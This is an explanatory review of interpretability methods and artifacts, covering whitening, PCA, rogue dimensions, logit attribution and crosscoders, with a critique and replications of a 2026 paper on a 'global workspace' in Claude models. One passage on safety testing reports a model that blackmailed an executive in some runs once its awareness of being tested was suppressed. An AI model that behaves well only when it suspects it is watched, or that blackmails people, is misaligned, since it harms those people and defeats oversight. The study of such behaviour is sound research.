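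In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata goes further, arguing that weak tools and ordinary architectural problems made neurons look much messier than they are. He helped produce some of the evidence he now rejects, including a well-known circuit in the image classifier InceptionV1. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later layers to recover. He now says no later neuron reads that combination.

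Cammarata's main evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He added architectural improvements that others had developed to help deep networks learn, kept the size and training data the same, and now finds 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. When he retrains the original architecture, its late layers are still messy, so better tools can't be the whole explanation. Smaller versions of the improved network had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, but these still didn't combine unrelated things.

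For language models, he compares results from different periods. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. Some apparent second jobs were artifacts of the tools. One neuron responded to the Titanic and to text that seemed unrelated, but it was often activating just before the word "boat", which one tool missed because it used only earlier words.

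The rise from 1.7% to 90% is much weaker evidence than the InceptionV1 comparison, because the models, the tools and the definition of "interpretable" all changed. Cammarata says the percentage depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what counts as one job, and he thinks it should serve only as a rough guide. A rotated control would help by applying the same audit to random directions in the same layer. The case for neurons would be strong if the audit found one main job for only 10% of those directions, but the 90% would be little evidence about neurons if it found one for 85%.

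Even a neuron that really responds to two features doesn't prove superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post, gives three other ways a neuron can become polysemantic. In the simplest, a network has two neurons and two features, but the features lie along the diagonals between the neuron axes. Each neuron then responds to both features, even though the network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. This weakens the old argument that polysemantic neurons imply superposition, but it doesn't show that the neurons are monosemantic.

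*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum post from November, objects that the results depend on which texts Goodfire used. A neuron might have one clear function on ordinary web pages but behave differently on jailbreaks, gibberish or patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. Those are the cases where people most need unexpected behaviour explained. The post contains no experiments, so it identifies a gap in the evidence but doesn't show that the neuron labels fail on such texts.

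The choice of texts also affects a result in a companion post by Goodfire. According to testingthewaters, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. That average could hide large increases on rare kinds of text. Even on ordinary text, a 2.9% increase may not be small, for the same reason that "loss recovered" can make an SAE look better than it is. With the illustrative exponent of −0.05 used earlier, a model trained with about 56% of the compute would have a 2.9% higher loss.

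testingthewaters also proposes a baseline that uses no interpretability at all, which is to ask whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt. If a "Titanic" neuron activates on a question about the Titanic, its label tells the researcher nothing new. It would be more informative if the neuron activated on a prompt that never mentions ships and the model then wrote about one.

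## Can rescaling or projecting activations create the structure in a picture?

Researchers often transform activations before measuring or plotting them, for example by rescaling the vectors, projecting thousands of dimensions onto two, or comparing vectors only by the angle between them. These steps can produce orderly patterns from random numbers, so a random control is useful only if it goes through the same steps as the real data.

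### Why whitening makes unrelated vectors nearly orthogonal

Whitening rescales a set of vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. Suppose some two-dimensional vectors have a standard deviation of 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) are about 11 degrees apart. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which gives (1, 1) and (1, −1), and these are at right angles. The general formula, which also removes correlations between the coordinates, is

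$$g(x) = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix.

In high dimensions, two random vectors are nearly orthogonal because the positive and negative terms in their dot product mostly cancel. If no direction is favoured, the cosine of the angle between them averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ dimensions. In 2,048 dimensions the standard deviation is 0.022, so about 95% of random pairs are within 2.5 degrees of a right angle. With raw activations, the terms cancel less because a few high-variance directions dominate the sum, an imbalance that whitening removes.

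### The dispute over the geometry of concepts

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, whitened the unembedding vectors of Gemma-2B's 256,000 tokens. They then looked for a vector for each concept, such as "animal", on which all animal words have the same projection and all other words project to zero. They required that making the model more likely to mention an animal not change the odds of a mammal against a bird, and proved that the "animal" vector must therefore be orthogonal to the difference between the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. They also represented a set of categories, such as mammal, bird and fish, as a polytope with one corner per category. Their figures projected the tokens onto two or three dimensions defined by the concept vectors, and the animal words clustered where the theory predicted.

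In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the same code on categories that shouldn't have this structure. One nonsense category, listed in an earlier post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, contains "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The nonsense categories produced the same kinds of picture as the animal categories. The animal categories still produced these kinds of picture when the critics replaced Gemma's unembedding vectors with random ones. Words for joy were centred near zero on the sadness axis, although the critics expected opposites to have negative values.

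The polytope pictures were weak evidence because almost any category vectors would have produced similar ones. Any three points not on a line form a triangle, and in 2,048 dimensions a few category vectors will almost never fall on a line by chance.

The way the categories are built can also produce the orthogonality. The critics imagine six tokens, a to f, whose whitened vectors have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. They call a, b and c "bleggs", and a alone a "lant". If each category's vector is the average of its tokens' vectors, the "blegg" vector has a dot product of 1/3 with both the "lant" vector and itself. The difference between the two vectors is therefore orthogonal to "blegg", although the categories mean nothing. The critics sum the token vectors, which would break this relation, but Park and colleagues' definition requires the average. The same thing happens whenever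 the smaller category's words are a subset of the larger one's and the token vectors are nearly orthogonal.

Park and colleagues' 2025 version has controls that address much of this. They took 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, estimated each concept vector from 70% of the category's words, and tested it on the rest. A nonsense category might fit the words used to build it, but it shouldn't fit new ones. On a scale where 1 means a word fully belongs to the category, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words close to 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the held-out words' average score also dropped to about 0.

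They also measured the cosine between each parent vector and the child vector minus the parent vector, which the theory says should be zero.

| Data | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Real vectors, all words | Near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, all words | Near 0 |
| Real vectors, with a randomly chosen parent | Far from 0 |
| Real vectors, separate 70% samples for parent and child | Near 0 |
| Shuffled vectors, separate 70% samples | About −0.2 |

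The randomly chosen parent is a weak control because subtracting an unrelated parent vector from a child vector of equal length gives a vector whose cosine with the parent is −0.71 by geometry alone. The shuffled vectors are more informative. With all the words included, they reproduce the orthogonality even though shuffling removes the meaning, as the critics argued. Sampling the child's and parent's words separately breaks the subset relation, because only about 70% of the child's sampled words also appear in the parent's sample. For random vectors and a parent with twice as many words as the child, the expected cosine is then about −0.24, close to what Park and colleagues found. With the real vectors, the cosine stays near zero, which suggests that words in a real category share a direction that doesn't depend on which words the researchers sample.

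*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* calls the original results "a trivial consequence" of whitening and high dimensionality. That criticism is fair for the pictures but overstated for the held-out results. The orthogonality still depends on whitening, since Park and colleagues found that it disappeared when they centred the vectors without whitening them. This dependence doesn't make the finding false, because their theory is about the whitened space, but a caption should identify the space in which the angles were measured.

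Exact orthogonality also holds better for averages than for individual words. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.13 on average and changed the contrast between mammals and reptiles by only −0.06. But the second change had a standard deviation of 1.22, so if the changes are normally distributed, about 40% of mammal–reptile pairs moved by more than one logit. The researchers estimated these vectors from all the words and did not report a shuffled version of the test.

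The two sides still disagree about whether the vectors for "joy" and "sadness" should point in opposite directions. Park and colleagues told the critics that they needn't, because some contexts make both kinds of word more likely. The critics worry that a space in which opposites look unrelated is a poor guide for steering. The angle between the vectors is hard to interpret in any case because it depends on the origin. If a researcher subtracted the midpoint of the two vectors instead of the average over the vocabulary, they would point in exactly opposite directions. The same would happen to any other pair of concepts if the researcher subtracted that pair's midpoint.

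Later work supports a weaker version of the original claim. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) finds that hierarchical geometry is real and robust but need not come from exactly orthogonal concept directions. It derives the structure from how often words appear near each other, and finds it in both language models and word2vec, an older method for turning words into vectors. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method works only for single-token concepts, so the method can't test whether "Babe Ruth" falls under "baseball player".

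### Smooth curves from random walks

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. Plotting only the first two components reduces points in thousands of dimensions to a flat picture. If the points have a natural order, such as successive steps of training, the picture often shows a smooth curve.

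Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, show that such a curve can appear even when every step is random. They consider a walk of $n$ steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps. For a long walk, the position on component $k$ at step $t$ is proportional to

$$\cos\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

and the component's share of the variance is

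$$\frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}.$$

The first component therefore accounts for 61% of the variance and the second for 15%, whatever the random steps were. Since $\cos 2\theta = 2\cos^2\theta - 1$, plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola. A researcher could easily mistake its bend for a turning point between two phases of training. When Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions, the curves closely matched the formula.

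The curves appear because each point in a random walk is the previous point plus one small step, so points are less similar the further apart they are in the sequence. PCA describes this gradual change with slow waves. Smoothing can create the same kind of similarity in pure noise, because neighbouring averages are computed from mostly the same values. Shinn raised this problem for neuroscience data in 2023. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) comments on that work and warns that PCA extracts particular statistical properties, which may not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

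The residual stream is also a running total, so a token's path through a model's layers could look like an arc even if the layers' updates had little to do with each other. One control is to shuffle the updates, add them up again in the new order and repeat the PCA. If the shuffled paths have the same shape and the PCA explains as much of their variance, the arc is not evidence of an ordered computation. Shuffling keeps the overall displacement from start to finish, which a second control could remove by randomly flipping the signs of the updates. Researchers who smooth their data have to shuffle it first, because shuffling afterwards would destroy the similarity between neighbouring points that the control needs to reproduce.

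Neither control shows that the real path is random. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared their theory with the training of two image classifiers and found that the variance was distributed much as in a random walk with drift. Training still improved those networks, but the smooth curve and the high share of variance would have appeared even without that improvement.

### When a few dimensions determine the similarity

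Cosine similarity is a common measure of how alike two activations are:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose two vectors have 1,000 dimensions. In 999 of them, each value is randomly 1 or −1, so the vectors have almost nothing in common there. In the last dimension, both have a value of 50. That dimension adds 2,500 to the dot product, while the others roughly cancel, so the cosine similarity is about 2,500 / 3,499 = 0.71. A reader would probably take this as strong similarity, although it comes from a single dimension whose value might be large for every token.

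*All Bark and No Bite* (2021) calls such dimensions "rogue dimensions" and finds that they dominate measures of similarity in transformer language models. These dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and of RoBERTa, a model related to BERT, the average cosine similarity between tokens in the first position was above 0.99. For tokens in other positions, the average was 0.623 in GPT-2 and 0.564 in RoBERTa. A cosine of 0.65 between two related words in GPT-2 would therefore be barely above average.

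A figure of cosine similarities should include the average for random token pairs from the same layer, matched by position. The researcher can also subtract each dimension's mean, divide by its standard deviation and recalculate the cosines. If related words are still more similar than random pairs, the result doesn't depend on a few large dimensions. But this rescaling gives noisy dimensions the same weight as informative ones. Like whitening, it also pushes the cosines of unrelated vectors towards zero, so the researcher should measure the gap between related and random pairs under the same scaling. Even if that gap is small, the model may still use the information in the smaller dimensions.

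### The frozen scale in logit attribution

A logit is a sum of contributions from a model's components only if one holds a rescaling step fixed. In GPT-2 this step is LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of the residual stream's values, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, and then applies learned weights. Because $\sigma$ depends on all the components together, direct logit attribution freezes it at its value in the normal run, then calculates each component's contribution separately.

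Suppose the components together push the residual stream by 12 units towards the correct answer and $\sigma$ is 4, so the logit is 3. One attention head supplies 6 of the 12 units, so its direct logit attribution is 6 / 4 = 1.5. If the researcher removes that head's output just before the last LayerNorm, 6 units remain, but $\sigma$ might also drop to 3. The logit would then be 6 / 3 = 2, so the head's direct effect is 1, a third less than its attribution. A component that pushes in an unrelated direction would get an attribution of 0, but removing it could still change every logit by changing $\sigma$.

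In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured this error for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, comparing the two estimates for the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average absolute error was 49% of the average size of the direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. Some heads may have much larger errors than others, and the measure ignores the direction of the errors, so we can't conclude that every head's bar in a figure is half its proper height. Part of the error might cancel in a logit difference, because a change in $\sigma$ can shift many logits together, but they did not test this.

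To confirm the cause, Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm. They replaced each $\sigma$ with a constant, one LayerNorm at a time, and trained the model a little more after each change. The error fell to 0%, as it must when the scale no longer varies. A control model that received the same amount of extra training but kept LayerNorm had an error of 58%, so the extra training alone did not remove the error.

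A researcher who wants direct effects in an ordinary model can recalculate $\sigma$ after removing each component, which only requires repeating the final output step. Using a model without LayerNorm is less straightforward, because it is a different model. Removing LayerNorm raised GPT-2 Small's loss on one test set from 2.79 to 2.88, and the models without it were more overconfident. Removing LayerNorm also didn't noticeably improve gradient-based estimates of patching effects, so errors in those estimates probably have other causes.

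The frozen scale is still reasonable for splitting up the logit the model produced. With it, two heads that each supply 6 units get 1.5 each, for a total of 3, while their direct effects could be 1 each, for a total of only 2. A direct effect is the predicted change in the logit if a component were removed, so the axis label should make clear which quantity the figure shows.

### Features that seem to exist only in the chat model

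A crosscoder is an SAE trained jointly on two models, such as a base model and the chat model that developers made from it. Each feature has one activation strength but two directions, one for reconstructing each model's activations. Researchers hoped to find what chat training had added by looking for features whose base direction had shrunk to nothing. They compared the lengths of the two directions, $d_{\text{chat}}$ and $d_{\text{base}}$, with the relative norm difference

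$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max(\lVert d_{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_{\text{base}} \rVert)}\right).$$

A value of 1 means the feature has no direction in the base model, 0 means it has none in the chat model, and 0.5 means its directions in the two models are equally long. A histogram of these values had three clear groups, which seemed to be features found only in the base model, features shared by both models, and features found only in the chat model.

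Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced many of the apparent chat-only features to the training loss. The standard loss limits the number of active features by penalizing each feature's activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions, which can shrink a weak direction to zero. In a simplified case where the penalty shortens every direction by 0.3, a feature with lengths of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model would end up with lengths of 0.7 and 0. Its $\Delta$ would rise from 0.85 to 1, although the base model does represent the concept.

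The penalty can also split a shared concept into two features. One feature with a length of 1 in both models incurs the same penalty as a chat-only feature and a base-only feature with a length of 1 each combined, so using the shared feature doesn't lower the loss.

Minder and colleagues tested this on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. For each feature that appeared to be chat-only, they took its direction in the chat model and calculated the scale that best fit the base model's activations. They divided this by the best scale for the chat model, so a ratio near 0 means only the chat model has the feature and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. To separate the two problems, they calculated the ratio once for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, where a shrunken direction would leave its information, and once for the part it reconstructed,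 where a split concept would show up.

Most of the standard crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the test. Many had ratios in the reconstructed part that overlapped with those of known shared features. The result depends partly on the cutoffs (0.2 for the unreconstructed part and 0.5 for the reconstructed part), but a crosscoder trained with the BatchTopK loss had more features that passed at every cutoff the researchers tried. BatchTopK limits how many features can be active instead of penalizing the lengths of their directions, so representing one concept with two features takes up two of the allowed places.

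To check whether the features affect behaviour, they then added selected features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's normal output. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, the half of the features with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap over the first few tokens of a response, and the other half closed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the features with the highest $\Delta$ did no better than those with lower values. When they ranked its features by the scaling test instead, the half that ranked best did almost as well as the best BatchTopK features.

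Some chat-specific features are therefore real, including ones that respond to false statements by the user and to requests the model should refuse. But neither crosscoder captured the whole difference between the models. Over full responses, the part of the activations the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all their features did. Minder and colleagues also can't tell whether a chat-specific feature is new or is an old one that now activates on different text, so even a feature that passes their test may predate chat training.

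## How did the figures of Anthropic's 2026 global workspace paper hold up?

In July 2026, Anthropic published a paper whose figures involve many of the choices discussed so far, including ranks, best layers, rescaled curves and shares of variance. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue that Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can report, hold in mind and reason with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes selected information available to many processes at once. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public, but the team released code and prompts for repeating the measurements on open models.

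### The Jacobian lens and J-space

The logit lens works badly in early layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, tries to correct this by first multiplying the activation by a matrix that estimates how a change at that layer carries through to the end of the model:

$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h^{L}_{s}}{\partial h^{\ell}_{t}} \text{ over prompts and positions } s \ge t, \qquad \text{readout} = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h^{\ell}_{t})\big).$$

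Here $h^{\ell}_{t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and token position $t$, $L$ is the last layer, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. The derivative measures how much a tiny change to $h^{\ell}_{t}$ would alter the final layer at position $t$ or later. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts to capture what an activation generally disposes the model to say, now or later. If $J_\ell$ left every vector unchanged, the result would be the logit lens.

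Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is the J-lens vector for one token. To swap two concepts, the researchers estimate how much of each token's vector an activation contains and exchange the two amounts. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet answers 8. After the researchers swap "spider" with "ant", it answers 6, although the prompt names neither animal.

J-space is the set of activations that are weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. Without the limit on the number of vectors, almost any activation could qualify, because there are more tokens than dimensions. Suppose a two-dimensional model has the J-lens vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If a sum may use only one of them, the closest match to the activation (2, 1) is (1.5, 1.5), which accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length. If it may use two, the match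 is exact. The share of an activation that lies in J-space therefore depends on the limit.

### What does the 6–7% measure?

Gurnee and colleagues report several shares of variance, each for a different quantity.

| Quantity | Share in J-space | J-lens vectors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Concept vector (activation on "Tell me about…" for one concept, minus the average for 100 others) | Median of 6–7% | 16 |
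| Probe for the unspoken step in a two-step question | Roughly 10–15% | 25 |
| Whole activation | At most 10%, beyond what equally many random directions explain | About 25 |

The 6–7% figure is a share of the vectors that represent particular concepts, so it does not measure how much of the model's activations, neurons or computation belongs to the workspace.

The small J-space part of the concept vectors had most of the effect on what Sonnet said. The researchers asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and name it, then tried to swap in a different one. With J-lens vectors, the new item reached the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. With only the J-space part of the concept vectors, it did so in 59%, and with only the rest of those vectors, in 5%.

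Anthropic's 2026 global workspace paper rescaled every change to the same size before comparing them. The J-space part, with 6.5% of the variance, has about 25% of the vector's length, while the remainder has 97%, so rescaling strengthens the J-space part almost fourfold relative to the remainder. The result shows that J-space directions have more effect per unit of length, but not that they contribute twelve times as much in an ordinary run. Rescaling probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because in a version of the injected-thought test, the remainder produced few reports of the concept even at several times the strength.

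Some of the gap also follows from how J-lens vectors are defined. They are directions that make the model more likely to say a word, so whatever is left after removing them should rarely make it say that word. Two-step questions are a better test because the model never says the intermediate concept. Swapping the J-space part of the probe changed the answer in 61% of those trials, and swapping the rest changed it in 28%. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the concept's J-space coordinates at their original values, so most of the remainder's effect seems to pass through J-space. Still, the gap between 61% and 28% is much narrower than the one between 59% and 5%.

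### How the scores were counted

Most of the swap results count how often the expected new answer ranks first. On 50 two-step questions, it ranked first in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Because these results are counts, the choice of axis or normalization can't inflate them.

The paper's examples are stronger than its average results. To show that many processes can read the same vector, the paper replaces the vector for France with the one for China, and Sonnet then gives China's capital, language and continent. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the swap worked 76 times (40%), or 101 times (53%) at double strength. It worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. The paper plots the success rate for all 16 kinds of question, so readers can see how unusual the example is.

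Gurnee and colleagues compared lenses by checking whether a known intermediate word appeared among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of words found against $\log k$ and measured the area under the curve. The J-lens beat the logit lens on all six sets of prompts, though only modestly on two. It also beat the tuned lens, which uses a trained map at each layer to predict the final output.

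Counting a hit at any layer favors a lens whose readings change with depth. Ten tokens at each of 25 layers could be 250 different tokens or the same ten repeated. The tuned lens tends to show the final answer from early on, so it has fewer chances to include the intermediate word. This can't easily explain the J-lens's lead over the logit lens, whose early readings are mostly noise and so vary a lot too. The J-lens also did better in a test that doesn't involve counting hits. Removing its directions changed the output on two-step questions about twice as much as removing either other lens's directions.

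All the intermediate words in that comparison were single tokens. In a separate test with 126 questions, the J-lens did well on single-token words and much worse on words the model splits into several tokens, such as "photosynthesis", because it has no vectors for them.

The choice of baseline matters most for the claim that models can deliberately hold a concept in mind. The researchers told a model to think about a concept, such as citrus fruits, while copying an unrelated sentence. A trial counted as a success if the concept ranked first at any layer and position. The main figure compares this with giving no instruction, where the success rate was about zero. An appendix adds a condition in which the prompt merely mentions the concept. The mention alone put the concept in J-space on most trials, and asking the model to focus on it raised the rate only modestly. The evidence that models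 can deliberately suppress a concept is better, because telling the model that the concept was irrelevant lowered the rate well below that of a bare mention.

### How the researchers chose the workspace layers

The paper numbers layers from 0 to 100 by depth and places the workspace between about 38 and 92. Gurnee and colleagues found this band by measuring how similarly the J-lens vectors are arranged in different layers, how often the lens predicts the next token, how sharply its readings peak, and how long one token remains the top reading as the text continues. These statistics change at similar depths. None of them uses the swap results, so the band isn't simply the range where swaps worked best.

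But they all come from the lens, so they can't rule out that earlier layers hold similar content in a form the lens can't read. The researchers acknowledge this and call their judgment of the upper boundary "somewhat post-hoc". They also warn that the boundaries look sharper than they are. They measured only 25 layers, about one for every four points on the scale, so a change spread over three points would look like a jump.

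The lower boundary has some independent support. The researchers blended the input vectors of two country names in varying proportions and tracked how close the activation was to each country. They scaled each trial so that the two pure cases were 0 and 1 at every layer. In early layers, the activation followed the blend roughly in proportion. From about layer 38, it switched abruptly from one country to the other. The scaling hides how far apart the pure cases are, but that doesn't affect a claim about the curve's shape. The early layers were scaled the same way and didn't show the switch.

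### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reply is by Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the two guides to activation patching discussed earlier. He and two junior researchers used an advance draft of the paper to repeat several experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They fitted their lens on 25 prompts, which should be enough, since Anthropic found that 10 worked almost as well as 1,000.

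| Experiment | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind | Moderate success |
| Blocks of similar layers | Four or five overlapping bands, less clean than the paper's three |
| Translation and typing errors | Replicated |
| Word association | Low score, which Nanda still counts as a success |
| Two-step facts | Swaps worked, but swapping the answer worked better |
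| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed to replicate |

Nanda says he replicated the paper's "core claims", mainly that models keep intermediate results in a shared internal format and that the J-lens helps find them. That summary is more favourable than the table. His confidence also relies heavily on Anthropic's own experiments, and he says he isn't convinced of all the finer details of the workspace's structure.

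Nanda's team summarized ranks with the harmonic mean, which weights the best ranks most heavily. If a lens ranks the right word 1st on one prompt and 1,000th on another, the harmonic mean is about 2, while the ordinary mean is 500.5. Even so, the word-association score was poor. Nanda blames the test, which accepted only one answer per prompt, and says that related words ranked much higher than other words in the examples he inspected. That explanation is reasonable, but he reached it after seeing the score, so it is weaker evidence than the translation result.

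The two-step result matters more because it bears on the paper's claim about reasoning. If the model completes "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" by first computing "France" and then "Paris", swapping France for China should change the answer to Beijing. But the swap could also work without a second step if the vectors for countries and their capitals overlap. For example, if the France vector contained 0.6 of the Paris vector, and the China vector contained 0.6 of the Beijing vector, swapping the countries would directly replace some of Paris with Beijing, and swapping the capitals themselves would do so more strongly.

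Gurnee and colleagues tested for this in Sonnet by applying the swaps at different depths. The intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests that Sonnet used the intermediate before it had computed the answer. Their plot covers only trials in which the swap succeeded, which is hard to avoid when measuring when a swap takes effect. In Qwen, the answer swap worked better throughout. Nanda thinks his questions were too easy and included too many closely related pairs, such as France and Paris. If so, the Qwen test couldn't distinguish reasoning from overlap, so it neither supports nor refutes the claim about Sonnet.

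He thinks the failures on poetry and arithmetic may be due to mistakes by his team or to a less capable model. He had found the arithmetic result in Claude among the most convincing. When Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the lens's ranking at successively later layers, and activation patching gives the same order. The patching result makes it unlikely that the sequence is an artifact of the lens, but it is still unknown whether other models show it.

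Nanda also questions a result about safety testing. In a scenario where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive, Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, and it never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After Anthropic's researchers removed the J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", Sonnet mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. They conclude that awareness of being tested was one cause of the good behaviour. Nanda's simpler explanation is that the intervention stopped the model from writing those words, and that writing them affects what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because the original model didn't attempt blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

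### Nanda's own steering examples

Nanda's team noticed that in Qwen, the lens often showed Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" after ambiguous sentences. When they subtracted the vectors for these tokens, the model became worse at recognizing puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay. In one example, the original model called "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" a classic pun, while the steered model praised the nutritional value of eggs.

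Nanda says he chose the printed completions to be illustrative. His team also chose the six test prompts because the tokens were prominent there, not because steering had worked on them. This is reasonable for studying what the tokens do, but it can't show how often they matter in ordinary text. For each prompt and vector, the team used the largest steering strength that kept the model coherent, and it scored only coherent answers that stayed on topic. With 50 runs per prompt, the rates for these six are fairly precise, but six prompts are a small sample for a claim about ambiguous sentences in general.

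Nanda, who calls the finding preliminary, reports that steering at a single position didn't work and that removing the tokens' directions, instead of subtracting extra amounts of them, was largely ineffective. These failures matter because strong negative steering can damage a model in ways that removing a direction does not.

### A replication that recovered five of six findings

*JLence*, a GitHub project, tested the method on one Mac, using four Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that five of six headline findings reproduced. That count overstates the evidence, because the first of the five is a check that the code calculates the lens correctly. Another compares the model's written statements about its desires with what the lens shows, and the project describes this comparison as anecdotal.

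A third finding comes from a single prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "Paris" highly several layers before the logit lens did. But the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, so a model could reach the answer by association without first identifying France. "France" appeared near the top in the largest model, which is better evidence for that intermediate step.

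The France-to-China swap changed answers about capital, language, continent and currency, as in Claude. The project also tested whether the swap affected a question about Germany's capital. It did not in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The 9-billion-parameter Gemma model gave "Berlin" a probability of 0.58 before the swap and "Beijing" a probability of 0.72 after it, so the swap evidently replaced something broader than France.

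Selectivity, one of the paper's central claims, did not hold up. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position in Sonnet. This barely affected simple tasks such as classifying sentiment, but accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero at the heaviest setting. Their figure for 14 tasks shows each score relative to unmodified Sonnet, with unmodified Haiku for comparison. The random-direction control is in another figure and covers only two-step questions and ordinary text prediction.

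Each task needs its own random control because any damage may lower performance more on harder tasks. If damage cuts the success rate of each reasoning step to 80%, the model completes a four-step task only 41% of the time. *JLence* ran such a control on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model.

| Directions removed | Drop in reasoning | Drop in simple tasks |
|---|---|---|
| J-space | 35.6% | 17.4% |
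| Random | 31.8% | 42.9% |

The project concludes that removing J-space directions doesn't selectively hurt reasoning, since removing random directions hurt it almost as much. The results on simple tasks are less damaging to the original claim, because removing J-space directions hurt those tasks far less than removing random ones did. The test also wasn't an exact repeat, because it removed 40 fixed directions instead of the most active ones at each position.

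The project's language test is a clearer failure. In Sonnet, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the answer to a question about a passage's language but not the language in which the model continued the passage. In the smaller models, the swap also changed the continuation to French. *JLence* suggests that this selectivity appears only in much larger models. That may be right, but its Germany check worked at 7 billion parameters and failed at 9 billion in a different model family, so size can't be the only factor.

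### GPT-2 and the problem of common words

A self-described beginner compared the J-lens with the logit lens on two early OpenAI models, GPT-2 small and medium, using 60 prompts. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token the model would predict next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference.

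This result is consistent with the paper, in which Gurnee and colleagues reported that the J-lens is also the worst of the three lenses at matching Sonnet's next-token predictions. They consider this a strength, since a lens that goes straight to the answer is less likely to show the steps before it. The GPT-2 test did not look for unspoken intermediate steps. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the next five tokens, which is more troubling because its design takes later tokens into account. Both models are very small by current standards, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2.

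The test also showed that a lens can get better rank scores by favouring common tokens. If a third of the tokens in a test text are among the 50 most frequent in the language, a lens that ignores the activation and always lists those 50 would place the right token in its top 50 a third of the time. In GPT-2 small, both lenses add a fixed amount to each token's score. The amount varies by token but is the same in both lenses, and it had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency. Removing it at the first layer worsened the logit lens's median rank from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, so the logit lens still ranked better.

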